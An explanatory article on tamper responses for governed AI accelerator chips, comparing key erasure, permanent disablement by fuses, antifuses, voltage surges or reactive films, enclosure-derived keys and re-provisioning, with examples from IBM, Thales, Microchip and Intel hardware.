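# Tamper responses for governed AI chips: erasing keys, disabling hardware or reporting

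## What a tamper response does in a governed AI chip

A governed AI chip is an accelerator (a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a data center GPU) with added hardware or firmware that helps verify or enforce rules on where the chip is and how its owner uses it. Researchers have proposed such chips to enforce export controls, check what developers report about large training runs, and support treaties between states that do not trust each other. None of these uses works if someone can open the device and alter it unnoticed, so the proposals include a secure enclosure, which is a physical boundary around the chip, board or rack that makes a breach noticeable. Some also include a tamper response, which is what the device does when its sensors detect an intrusion.

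Suppose a sealed accelerator is being shipped to a data center when the electrical resistance of the wire mesh in its enclosure wall suddenly changes. Someone may be drilling into it, or a forklift driver may have dropped the crate. The device has no network connection, nobody is watching it, and an attacker may be moments away from the secrets inside. It has to respond before anyone can find out the cause.

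Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs), the hardened devices in which banks and cloud companies store cryptographic keys, already deal with this situation. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a manual page for its nShield modules, describes a unit that automatically resets to its factory state after a tamper event, provided it has power and its lid is closed. People then inspect the unit for signs of tampering, and contact Entrust if they find any and the event happened in transit.

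A governed chip could respond to tampering in four ways. Zeroization erases the keys and other secrets in the device. Permanent disablement damages the accelerator or irreversibly changes a setting so that it never computes again. A reversible lock stops the chip until an authorized party lets it run again, usually after an inspection. Recording and reporting leaves the chip working and alerts someone who can investigate the event.

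### What the enclosure guards

One of the most developed proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing the accelerator, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can check everything that goes in or out. If a separate circuit detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both processors. Designers can also have it blow a large number of microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the accelerator.

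One of those secrets is the attestation key, which the device uses to sign statements proving that it is genuine and unmodified. The verifier (a regulator, a treaty body or a customer) believes the statements because nobody else should have the key. Anyone who copies it can sign false ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a location check in which a server at a known place measures how quickly a chip returns a signed reply. Another machine near that server could use a copied key to send the reply while the real chip runs on another continent.

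The enclosure may also protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of the flexHEG series that a thief can steal the model by extracting the weights from a single device.

A governed chip also has logic that checks the rules. This logic might count arithmetic operations, or refuse to run the accelerator without a valid operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. An intruder who resets the counter or cuts the logic out of the circuit gains one ungoverned accelerator, but Petrie and Aarne note that getting around a licensing scheme might require modifying thousands or millions of chips.

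Keys and weights are information, and deleting them in time fully protects them. The rule-checking logic guards the chip's ability to compute, which remains in the silicon after all the keys are erased. O'Gara and colleagues make the same distinction and add that destroying functionality is harder than deleting information. A response that is adequate against key theft can therefore be nearly useless against someone who only wants to run the accelerator.

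### The owner as attacker

Ordinary chip security protects the owner's interests. A bank buys a hardware security module (HSM) to keep thieves, and its own repair staff, away from the keys that protect customers' PINs. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, describes early modules in which opening the lid destroyed the keys, so that an engineer repairing the module could not steal them. Custodians whom the bank trusted loaded the keys again once the engineer had finished.

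A governed chip's rules, by contrast, bind its owner. The owner therefore has a motive to break in, and also has the building, the tools and as much time as the job takes. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a different threat model from the one behind most work on chip security. It also rules out the familiar arrangement in which the owner's employees reload the keys or clear the alarm.

How hard a chip's owner will try to tamper with it depends on the setting. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguish three. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very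 heavily and are "indifferent to this being discovered". CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including a company that would rather not comply with a regulation.

IBM engineers proposed an older classification in 1991, which Anderson reproduces. It ranks attackers by skill and money, from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organizations. The CNAS scheme adds fear of exposure, which is probably more useful for tamper responses because reporting can deter only attackers who mind being reported. The scheme therefore distinguishes covert adversaries, who will tamper only if they are unlikely to be caught, from overt adversaries, who do not mind being caught.

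Petrie and Aarne consider who might tamper with the chips. An AI developer under domestic regulation is a covert adversary. Any employee could become a whistleblower, so the developer can tell only a few trusted people and tamper with only a few chips, perhaps ones it could plausibly report as lost. However, the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which they use as a comparison, involved dozens of employees. A state pretending to comply with a treaty is also covert, but it might assign hundreds of specialists. A state that openly breaks the treaty might use thousands, and once they have a method that works, they can repeat it on every accelerator in the country.

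A state that hides its violations can start violating the treaty openly overnight. It would then attack the chips it installed while the treaty held, which have whatever tamper response their designers chose years earlier.

The owner is an ally again only when the worry is that a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee will steal weights. In that case, the developer wants the enclosure to hold as much as anyone does.

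### Resisting, revealing and responding

Three terms describe how an enclosure can deal with tampering. A tamper-resistant enclosure, such as a bank safe or the hard resin around a circuit board, makes intrusion slow and expensive. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of intrusion that an inspector can find afterwards, such as a broken seal. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion as it happens and acts on it automatically.

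One device can be all three. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines IBM's 4765 cryptographic coprocessor, which is encased in opaque resin that is hard to remove. A printed mesh surrounds the device, with conducting tracks at most 300 micrometers apart on the most sensitive layer. Cutting the mesh triggers a response that erases the keys.

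Petrie and Aarne would use tamper evidence to discourage covert adversaries. Against overt ones, they want a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator, since otherwise a promise about future use lasts only until the owner removes the hardware that enforces it. Tamper evidence, though, probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could have it ready sooner, and CNAS considers it potentially sufficient wherever inspectors can visit from time to time. It also does not have to be very good. Petrie and Aarne concede that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do that to a large fraction of a data center without detection.

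Some proposals also use the word "tamper-proof". O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to defeat, and probably no enclosure on sale meets that standard against a state. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but still expected that nation-states could compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

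### From sensor reading to action

The simplest tamper response hardly involves a decision. In early HSMs, the power supply for the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

Detecting tampering subtler than an open lid requires measurement. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) built a system that covers every step from measurement to response. Antennas inside a metal case send and receive radio waves, and the pattern they pick up depends on everything in the case. The system takes a reference measurement at setup, then keeps measuring and compares each result with the reference. The two never match exactly, because fans turn and components warm up, so the designer has to choose how large a difference to tolerate. When the difference exceeds that threshold, a monitor raises the alarm and the protected computer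 deletes its confidential data.

The usable threshold depends on the surroundings. In an empty metal box, Staat and colleagues detected a needle 0.1 mm thick pushed 16 mm inside. In a running server, they showed reliable detection over ten days for a needle 1 mm thick pushed in 40 mm. The difference is a fair indication of how much fans, heat and changing workloads reduce sensitivity. Lowering the threshold to catch the finer needle also causes more false alarms, which are responses triggered by something other than tampering. Anderson treats this as the same tradeoff found in any burglar alarm.

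Nobody has good numbers for this tradeoff in AI accelerators. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, argues that security assessments based on tamper detection are statistical problems, and reports that most of the necessary statistics do not exist. It found few works that measured how much disturbance a realistic attack causes, and no comprehensive study of how much readings vary with the environment or between manufactured units. Accelerators are also unusually hot places for a sensor. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while IBM specifies its 4765 module for surroundings between 10 and 35 °C.

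In practice, engineers choose the response to a crossed threshold long before any tampering occurs, when they wire the alarm to an action. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one component. Presumably, one faulty sensor could then trigger the response too. Petrie and colleagues keep the detection and response circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. This matters a great deal under a treaty, because a hidden command that destroyed a rival's accelerators would be a weapon. But the separation also means that the circuit cannot get outside confirmation before it responds.

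A tamper response also usually cannot distinguish one cause from another. *Tamper Events*, from Thales' manual for its Luna modules, lists overheating, removal of the card and intrusion into the chassis as tamper events. Any of them locks the module, and by default it stays locked until a security officer clears the condition.

### The race against the intruder

An automatic response protects a secret only if it finishes first:

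*time to detect + time to respond < time the intruder needs to reach the secret*

The response time and the time the attacker needs are both measured from the first disturbance that the sensors could pick up. Tamper resistance helps by lengthening the attacker's time, which is one reason to put resin around a mesh. For some attacks, Petrie and Aarne want response times closer to milliseconds than to seconds. That is too fast for a person to intervene and leaves barely any time to log the event. According to the *tamper behavior* page of Thales' Luna documentation, a tamper event happens too quickly for the module to record it at the time. The administrator reads about it after a restart, in log entries that include one about zeroization "for unknown reason".

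Permanent disablement also depends on speed, because it has to destroy the accelerator before the intruder can disconnect the mechanism that destroys it.

A report can take far longer, provided the evidence survives and somebody acts on it before the attacker gets much benefit. If the concern is that an owner will train a forbidden model on tampered chips over several months, an inspector who arrives within a week is early enough and can work out whether the cause was an attack or an accident. If a key has been copied, the inspector cannot undo that, but the verifier can stop trusting the device. In both cases someone must learn of the event, and a chip that has just erased its attestation key can no longer sign a message about it. Petrie and Aarne propose having every accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating the ones that miss their schedule.

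### Power for an unplugged device

Sensors need electricity, so an attacker can start by unplugging the device. Staat and colleagues therefore treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring system while it was off.

Traditionally, a battery powers the tamper-monitoring circuit. Immler and colleagues explain that the manufacturer arms the circuit at the factory and the battery keeps it running for the life of the product, including shipping, when the device may face rougher handling and lower temperatures than it does in service. The same battery powers the memory that holds the keys, so if it runs out, monitoring stops but the keys are also erased. One of the HSMs they describe, from HP, uses ten batteries. A chip that must destroy itself also needs enough stored energy inside the enclosure to do so.

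Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the industry should try to move away from batteries. Batteries add weight, rule out long storage and complicate shipping, and the little current they can spare makes sensitive measurement difficult. O'Gara and colleagues call a battery inside the enclosure a reasonable solution for active monitoring, and suggest planning for its failure, for instance with capacitors that trigger the response when the battery is nearly empty. This prevents an attacker from simply waiting for the battery to run out, but governed chips left in a warehouse would eventually trigger the response too, and the owner would lose all of them if the response is permanent disablement.

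Obermaier and Immler favor an alternative called a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in an object. O'Gara and colleagues also want researchers to explore it. Immler and colleagues built one into an enclosure cover and evaluated 115 of the covers. Each time the device starts, it measures the electrical properties of the cover's mesh and computes the key from them. If someone has drilled through the mesh since the last start, the device computes the wrong key and the data stay encrypted. This requires no battery. Petrie and Aarne see three limits. First, deriving the key may take seconds, so a running device still needs active sensors. Second, an attacker could probe the secret while the device reads it, unless designers arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wiring without first destroying the function. Third, losing the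 key stops the accelerator only if the encrypted data include something it cannot run without, such as its firmware. A capable attacker would need only one copy of that firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to use it on every chip.

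## Erasing the chip's keys

Zeroization destroys a device's secrets and leaves the rest of the hardware unchanged. A signing key is only a few hundred bits long, so a circuit can wipe it quickly and with little energy. How much this hinders an attacker depends on what the key was for.

### Where the key sits and what removes it

Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 accelerator during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms. The H100 checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in control software) when it starts, and can issue signed reports about its own state. Other accelerators derive the key that signs such reports, called the attestation key, from another secret in the hardware. *BOLT* (2025), a design for accelerators that handle private data, assumes that attackers cannot forge either kind of key.

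A fused key survives without power, which makes the chip easy to store but means that cutting the power doesn't erase the key. An attacker can take the unpowered chip to a laboratory and take as long as they need to try to read the key. Immler and colleagues reject storing keys in permanent memory for this reason. Erasing a fused key would presumably require a circuit that blows the remaining fuses until every bit reads the same, and enough stored energy to run it.

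HSM makers often use battery-backed memory instead, which loses its contents when it loses power. Thales explains in its administrator guide, *SafeNet ProtectServer PCIe HSM Installation*, that the keys last about 30 seconds after someone disconnects the battery, because capacitors continue to supply power. That delay hardly matters during maintenance, but it is far too long when an intruder is already inside. A serious tamper response therefore overwrites the memory rather than waiting for it to fade.

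Erasure also has to reach every copy of the keys, including those a chip in use holds in its working memory. An accelerator in a cluster may hold other chips' keys as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each governed chip encrypt its outgoing data with a temporary session key and share that key with every chip it sends data to. If a chip erased only its attestation key, an intruder who recovered the session keys from it could still read or forge traffic from all the chips that had shared theirs with it.

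### What happens at the next challenge

The verifier routinely sends each chip a challenge that includes an unpredictable random number. A healthy chip signs the number together with a description of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key it has on file for that chip. A chip that has erased its attestation key after a tamper alarm cannot produce a valid signature, so the verifier receives either no reply or one that fails the check. A broken cable would also prevent a reply, so the verifier still has to find out what happened.

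If the chip erases its key before an intruder can copy it, the intruder cannot use the key on another machine to answer challenges. The chip can still compute, but it can no longer attest to others. A cloud customer who checks attestation before sending confidential data will not send it any. The chip also cannot join a cluster of governed chips under Petrie and Aarne's protocol, because the others would encrypt their session keys to its public key and it no longer has the private key to decrypt them. But the missing key does not prevent its owner from connecting it to other chips in the same condition and training a model on that cluster.

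*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says a verifier might want a chip to sign certificates of what it computed, or to block forbidden work. Blocking would help even in a data center that a state never declared, where certificates would not because nobody would know to request them. If an owner breaks into a declared chip and its attestation key is lost, the chip in effect becomes an undeclared one.

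That may still be enough against a covert adversary, such as a company that would have to explain to an inspector why a chip in its inventory had stopped responding. It matters less to an overt adversary, which loses only the ability to prove things it no longer wants to prove.

### A key that the chip needs to start

Erasing a chip's keys stops it from working only if one of them is a boot key, a secret the chip needs to start. To create a boot key, designers have to encrypt something the chip needs, usually its firmware, and keep the decryption key in erasable memory. Ordinary secure boot does not provide a boot key, because it checks the firmware's signature with the manufacturer's public key, and there is no point in erasing a key that anyone can look up.

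At each start, a small program fixed in the chip would read the boot key, decrypt the firmware, check its signature and run it. If a tamper response erased the boot key, the encrypted firmware would still be in storage, but the chip could not decrypt it.

Erasing the boot key has no effect on a running chip until the next restart, because the chip has already decrypted its firmware and loaded it into working memory. An attacker who kept the power on could go on using the accelerator, so the response must also clear the working memory or force a restart. In Immler and colleagues' design, the circuit that monitors the enclosure sends the main system a continuous "heartbeat" signal. When the circuit detects tampering, it stops the heartbeat and raises an alarm, and the main system wipes the secrets it was using.

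### One leaked copy of the firmware

Petrie and Aarne objected to keys derived from the enclosure because a single employee could leak the firmware for every chip. The same objection applies equally to a boot key in battery-backed memory.

The cost of reviving a number of erased chips is roughly:

*total cost = cost of obtaining the firmware once + number of chips × cost of making one chip accept it*

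The cost of the leak does not grow with the number of chips, so for a state with 100,000 accelerators, even a very expensive espionage operation adds little per chip. Someone who defeats one enclosure might also extract the firmware without an employee's help, because it exists in readable form inside every running chip.

Petrie and Aarne do not estimate the remaining cost, which is that of making each chip accept the leaked copy. A signature check adds little to this cost, because the leaked firmware carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. Some chips have rollback protection, so they refuse any firmware older than a version number stored in their secure memory. This would block an old leaked copy on chips that have since been updated, but an owner planning to break the rules could choose not to update them.

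The decryption step is a better obstacle. If the chip decrypts everything it loads, unencrypted firmware comes out as nonsense, and the attacker has to install a new boot key or make the chip skip the step. This has to be done on every chip, which is probably hard the first time but much easier once a team has a repeatable method. One leaked copy of the firmware therefore removes the protection that secrecy provided, but it isn't quite enough to restore every chip.

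Giving each chip a different boot key is worthwhile because someone who extracts the key from one chip then cannot decrypt the storage of the others. It does not stop the firmware from leaking, though, since every key protects the same firmware.

The encrypted contents would also have to differ from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's tuned coefficients, which are presumably settings that the factory adjusts for each chip. Coefficients stolen from one chip might then be useless on another. However, as they point out, an attacker with the tuning procedure could work out new ones, and the procedure is another secret that the manufacturer's staff share. The manufacturer might also keep a file of every chip's coefficients for repairs, and an attacker with a copy could restore any of the chips. A chip might even run tolerably well on average values.

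Device-specific secrets would therefore make each chip take more work to revive, perhaps a session of retuning instead of a quick software installation. That might discourage a company from reviving a few dozen chips in secret, but it seems unlikely to stop a state with its own chip engineers and a strong reason to want the hardware back.

### The IBM 4769

IBM's 4769, an HSM on a plug-in card, stops working if it loses its device key. IBM ships each card with this key in battery-backed memory, and the card signs test messages with it to show that it is genuine and untampered. In the installation manual, IBM (2021) warns that if any tamper sensor trips, "by tampering or accident", the card erases its protected memory, including the device key. The card is then permanently inoperable, and IBM offers no way to recover it. Removing battery power has the same effect.

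The card's public security policy, which IBM (2021) wrote for its FIPS 140 certification, specifies that only a hard tamper erases the secrets. Hard tampers include a break or short circuit in the mesh, a battery below 2.4 volts, an attempt to reconfigure the tamper controller, and a temperature above about 90 °C. A soft tamper, such as a temperature above about 83 °C or a slightly irregular supply voltage, holds the card in reset until conditions return to normal, and the secrets survive. The temperature limits therefore leave a few degrees between a reset and irreversible erasure, but the mesh has no such margin, because one broken track is enough to erase the secrets.

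After a hard tamper, the card clears a special fast-erasing memory in less than a millisecond. When someone next switches the card on, its startup program cannot find the secrets that memory held and never finishes, so the administrator sees a card that fails to initialize.

The device key serves as both an attestation key and a boot key. It also signs the certificate for the device key that replaces it, so each key certifies the next in a chain that goes back to IBM's root key. Erasing the device key breaks the chain, and the card cannot repair it because it would have no key left to certify any new one it generated.

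IBM evidently thinks the rule is a good one, since it has used it for both older and newer cards. IBM's *POWER7 information* describes the same erasure in an older card, which also cannot operate afterwards. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* lists the latest card as "permanently inoperable on tamper detection" too.

The 4769's response to tampering does not prove that key erasure can disable an accelerator. The card's processors are physically intact after a tamper event. They are out of use because the startup program will not continue, and an attacker who replaced that program might get them running again. Hardly anyone would bother, since the card is valuable for the customers' keys inside it and for IBM's assurance that it is genuine. After a tamper event both are gone, and only a modest computer remains. An accelerator that loses its keys still has its processors, which are nearly everything that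 made it worth buying.

IBM can also have a card erased on purpose. The security policy describes a command that triggers the tamper response from software. Each command is unique and can only be created with IBM's cooperation. This might be useful for retiring a card safely, but it is also the kind of remote trigger that Petrie and colleagues want to rule out for governed chips.

### PolarFire's two kinds of erasure

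Microchip, a US chipmaker, lets customers choose how much its PolarFire chips erase. These chips are FPGAs, whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. *Zeroization*, a page of the PolarFire documentation, describes two modes. The "like new" mode destroys the customer's data and keys and returns the chip to its factory state, so that someone can program it again. The "non-recoverable" mode, which is the default, also destroys the factory's own keys, the device certificate and the factory data, after which nobody can use the chip.

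(PolarFire also has milder responses that erase nothing.)

The "like new" mode lets Microchip's intended customers recover easily from a false alarm, because they can reload their design and keep using the chip. In a governed chip, the same mode would leave the factory keys inside a device that someone may have just broken into. If the chip attests with one of those keys, the mode would erase the owner's secrets but not the key the verifier relies on. A regulator would want to control which mode the chip uses, but Microchip leaves that choice to the customer.

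The chip's method for completing an interrupted zeroization also seems well worth copying. The chip sets a marker before it starts erasing and checks for the marker at every startup, so if someone cuts the power partway through, the erasure resumes when the power returns. An attacker who never restores the power might still gain something, but cannot switch the chip back on and find some of its secrets intact.

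The chip also clears each memory and verifies that it is clear. It then issues a certificate of erasure, which someone can retrieve through a wired connection even in the non-recoverable mode. The certificate contains the chip's serial number, a digest (a short mathematical fingerprint) of the erased memory, and a number chosen by the person requesting the certificate. That number stops anyone from passing off an old certificate as new.

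Such a certificate would be more useful to a verifier than silence. An inspector could confirm that a particular chip had erased itself completely and cross its key off the list with some confidence. But the certificate cannot show that nobody copied the key beforehand. The chip must also authenticate the certificate, which is difficult when it is erasing all its keys. It might have to sign the certificate just before erasing the last key, or reveal a value that the verifier had arranged with the factory in advance.

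### Keys derived from the enclosure

The methods described so far store the key, so a circuit must destroy it in time. A physical unclonable function in the enclosure wall avoids storing it. At the factory, Immler and colleagues' device measures tiny electrical differences in its cover's mesh, computes a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data and discards the key. It keeps only some correction data to help it recompute the same key later. At every start, it first checks the mesh for broken or touching tracks, then measures it again, recomputes the key and decrypts the data.

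Deriving the key from the cover removes the need for a battery but not for active sensors, partly because the derivation might take seconds, as Petrie and Aarne estimate. Immler and colleagues' prototype takes 384 milliseconds to measure the cover enough times to average out the noise, and they think a more parallel circuit could take a single set of readings in under 5 milliseconds. Their device still monitors the cover's mesh after startup to catch attacks in progress, rather than relying on recomputing the key. It wipes its working secrets if a reading drifts too far or changes too fast.

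Heat is the harder problem. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) examined how temperature and drilling change the readings. Warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C moved some of them by as much as 1,500 units. The key comes from natural variation between covers, which has a standard deviation of about 2,240 units, so ordinary warmth can shift a reading by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The device therefore needs error correction to get the same key on a hot day. But error correction works the same way whether heat or drilling changed the readings, and if it corrects large enough changes, the device will still recover its key after an attacker drills through the cover.

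Garb and colleagues used a code that corrects small disturbances but leaves an attacker who has drilled a hole with too little information to recover the key. In simulation, that attacker would still have to search about 2^100 possible keys, which is infeasible. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated that in one practical scenario, reaching the usual standard of 2^128 takes at least 459 measured cells, each read to a precision of 3 bits. Immler and colleagues' cover supplies 128 cells, though with finer readings, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that covers for high-security devices will need a denser or larger mesh than the prototypes have. A cover around an accelerator would also be exposed to much more heat.

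The device must also get its key right nearly every time. Maringer and Hiller give targets of no more than one failure in a million attempts, or even one in a billion. If 100,000 accelerators each restarted once a day, about 37 starts a year would fail across the fleet at one in a million, and about one every 27 years at one in a billion. If random noise caused the failure, trying again would probably work.

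A key derived from the cover can therefore survive a false alarm. If heat or noise triggers the alarm, the cover is still intact and in principle will yield the right key again once it has cooled down, whereas a battery-backed key can't be recovered after it is erased. Designers give up this advantage if they have the device blow fuses when it detects an attack, as Immler and colleagues suggest for devices that must become permanently inoperable. Without the fuses, a device that detected a real intruder would also start normally afterwards if its cover was undamaged.

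### Issuing a new key

After a false alarm, the owner of an erased chip has an undamaged accelerator that cannot prove anything, or cannot start. Re-provisioning gives it a new key. Existing products and proposals suggest roughly how this would go:

1. An inspector works out what set off the alarm and checks that nobody has altered the device.
2. The chip generates a new pair of keys internally, as IBM's cards do, so that the private key never leaves it.
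3. An authorized party signs a certificate for the new public key.
4. Every verifier removes the old public key from its list and adds the new one.
5. If the chip also lost its boot key, someone encrypts a copy of the firmware for it and loads it.

The owner cannot be the authorized party, since a governed chip has to enforce rules on its owner. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, because it certified the original key and, according to Petrie and Aarne, would typically supply the list of public keys. Under a treaty, though, the manufacturer is probably a company in one of the rival states. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production could publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. They also want a governed chip's rules to change only when enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve. Designers could require the same approval for new keys, but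 either side could then delay repairs to the other's chips, which would make false alarms a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one.

The inspection is the weakest step. The inspector has to decide whether a sealed box has been altered since it left the factory, and can't rely on the chip's own reports because the chip has just lost the key that authenticated them. Opening the enclosure would ruin it. A scratch or hole on the outside would suggest tampering, but an unmarked surface would be much weaker evidence that the box is intact. An enclosure-derived key offers a better test, because a cover that still produces the old key has probably not been drilled. Where doubt remains, the safest course is to send the chip back to a trusted factory, open it, examine the board and fit a new enclosure, which makes re-provisioning similar to buying a refurbished chip.

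All this makes re-provisioning a target. An attacker who has failed to steal a key can alter the chip's rule-checking logic, falsely report an accident, and ask for a new key. If the inspector is fooled, the attacker gets a modified chip with genuine credentials and the verifier's approval, which is more useful than a stolen key. Repair centers that restore boot keys will also need readable firmware, or a service that encrypts it for them, and this creates more places where the leak that Petrie and Aarne worry about could occur.

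The signing key that certifies new keys is even more valuable. A stolen attestation key lets someone impersonate one chip, but a stolen signing key lets them create credentials for any number of nonexistent chips, unless verifiers also check each chip against a separate list. IBM avoids most of this risk by never reviving an erased 4769, so its customers must replace the card whenever a false alarm erases it.

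## Permanently disabling the accelerator

After a chip erases its keys, an overt adversary can still remove the rule-checking logic and keep using the chip. If tampering destroyed the hardware, the adversary would have no reason to open the chips.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) makes it a basic requirement that nobody can bypass the rule check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, "without rendering the computing device permanently inoperable". The memo's reason is that penalties imposed afterwards are little use if the violation has already led to a catastrophe.

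Disablement changes what the attacker gets:

*accelerators gained = accelerators attacked × chance that the response fails*

Suppose a state breaks into 100,000 chips and the response works 95% of the time. The state keeps 5,000 working accelerators if the response disables the chips, but all 100,000 if it only erases keys that the chips can run without. The success rate would probably fall, though, because the state could sacrifice a few hundred chips to learn how to defeat the mechanism on the rest.

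The damage also has to cost more to repair than the chip is worth, and the proposed methods differ most in this respect.

### Blown fuses

A chip's fuses are microscopic links that a pulse of current can permanently change. Customers can already buy chips that use them to disable themselves. Intel's (2021) security guide for the Stratix 10, an FPGA, lists five categories of tamper response, and customers can add "device self-kill" for each detection method. A later Intel settings manual (2022) confirms that this fuse permanently disables the FPGA. Intel's *Agilex 7 Device Security Manual* (2023) describes a newer family of chips that first wipe or zeroize themselves, then program fuses that prevent them from ever configuring again. When Intel published the manual, it still planned to add that feature in a future software release.

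Permanent disabling works particularly well on an FPGA, which does nothing until it loads a configuration. A fuse that blocks loading therefore disables the whole chip. A GPU's arithmetic circuits are built into the silicon, so a fuse can only stop them by cutting off something they depend on, such as the firmware or the clock signal. If one small circuit reads the fuse and controls whether the chip starts, an attacker only has to defeat that circuit. This is presumably why Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design specifies many fuses.

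Intel seems wary of its self-kill feature, which permanently disables the chip. According to Intel's *Anti-Tamper Responses*, the chip does not respond to tampering by default, and a customer who selects self-kill must also create and sign a certificate that permits it. In a governed chip, someone other than the owner would have to control that permission.

### Antifuses spread through the die

An antifuse starts as a gap, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the accelerator's die (the piece of silicon that holds its circuits) and designing the chip to work only while they form a particular pattern. A tamper alarm would activate antifuses across the chip.

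Spreading the damage across thousands of connections among the arithmetic circuits makes it hard to repair. A laboratory can cut or add individual connections in a finished chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that O'Gara and colleagues say is getting cheaper, but repairing thousands of them on each chip would be far more work. Petrie and Aarne call the method highly effective, although for accelerators it exists only as a design.

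Space on the chip is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking blocks through a chip and puts each block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take fewer than 400 million transistors, compared with about 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. An antifuse cell is much simpler than one of those blocks, but it needs wiring that can deliver the higher voltage.

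Time is a bigger problem, because nobody can add antifuses to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building governance hardware into all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

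### Deleted calibration constants

O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting critical calibration constants, the settings that a chip's input and output circuits need to exchange data reliably at high speed. An accelerator that cannot read its memory or exchange data with neighboring chips is useless for training a model. Deleting a few numbers takes hardly any energy and produces no heat. A firmware update might add this function to existing chips if they keep the constants in rewritable memory.

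It is also the least permanent of these methods, because anyone who can supply workable values, for instance from a leaked tuning procedure, can make the chip work again. Many high-speed links also measure and adjust some of their own settings each time they start, so the hardware might recover part of what the tamper response deleted.

### Excess voltage

Petrie and Aarne's simplest proposal is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into critical parts of the chip when the sensors detect tampering. The surge overloads and breaks the circuits. The main die needs no changes, so they consider this a good option for retrofitting.

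The best evidence comes from a circuit much smaller than an accelerator. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, 2025) describes a physical unclonable function that destroys the circuits from which it derives its key. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) explains that the chip applies 2.5 volts to transistors built for less than 1 volt. The extra current pushes metal atoms out of place in the narrow wires until the wires break, and the insulation inside the transistors fails and short-circuits them. Hunt-Schroeder's dissertation draws on test chips from 12, 5 and 3 nanometer manufacturing processes, so the same physics probably applies to the transistors in current accelerators.

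But those circuits hold only a key, and the rest of the chip can keep computing after they are destroyed. Destroying an accelerator's arithmetic circuits in the same way would take far more energy. A B200 giving off 1,200 watts at roughly 1 volt draws about 1,200 amps, and engineers design its power network to hold the voltage steady when demand jumps. The capacitors would have to overwhelm that network or damage a small, indispensable part of the die. If the surge only burns out the voltage regulators on the circuit board, the attacker can replace them.

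### Reactive films

Nanothermite is a mixture of very fine reactive particles that burns fast and extremely hot. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a capacitor inside the enclosure ignites a thin layer covering the die. Chemical energy does the damage, so the device has to store only enough electricity to start the reaction.

Researchers have tried this on small chips. Pandey and Mastrangelo, at the University of Utah, coated a microchip with a film that burned and melted the chip's surface, including the electronics there. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* presents an add-on module that destroys a memory chip within a few milliseconds and fits on any chip without a special design. In a related poster, Rossi, Sevely and colleagues report igniting the material in under 50 microseconds. They used 400 milligrams of it to destroy a silicon chip of about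 120 cubic millimeters in less than 10 milliseconds.

That is fast, but IBM's 4769 clears its secrets in under one millisecond. An accelerator that holds valuable weights or keys should therefore erase them first and burn the chip afterwards. Burning a large accelerator may also be difficult, because it has several times as much silicon as the test chip and sits under a cooler that carries heat away.

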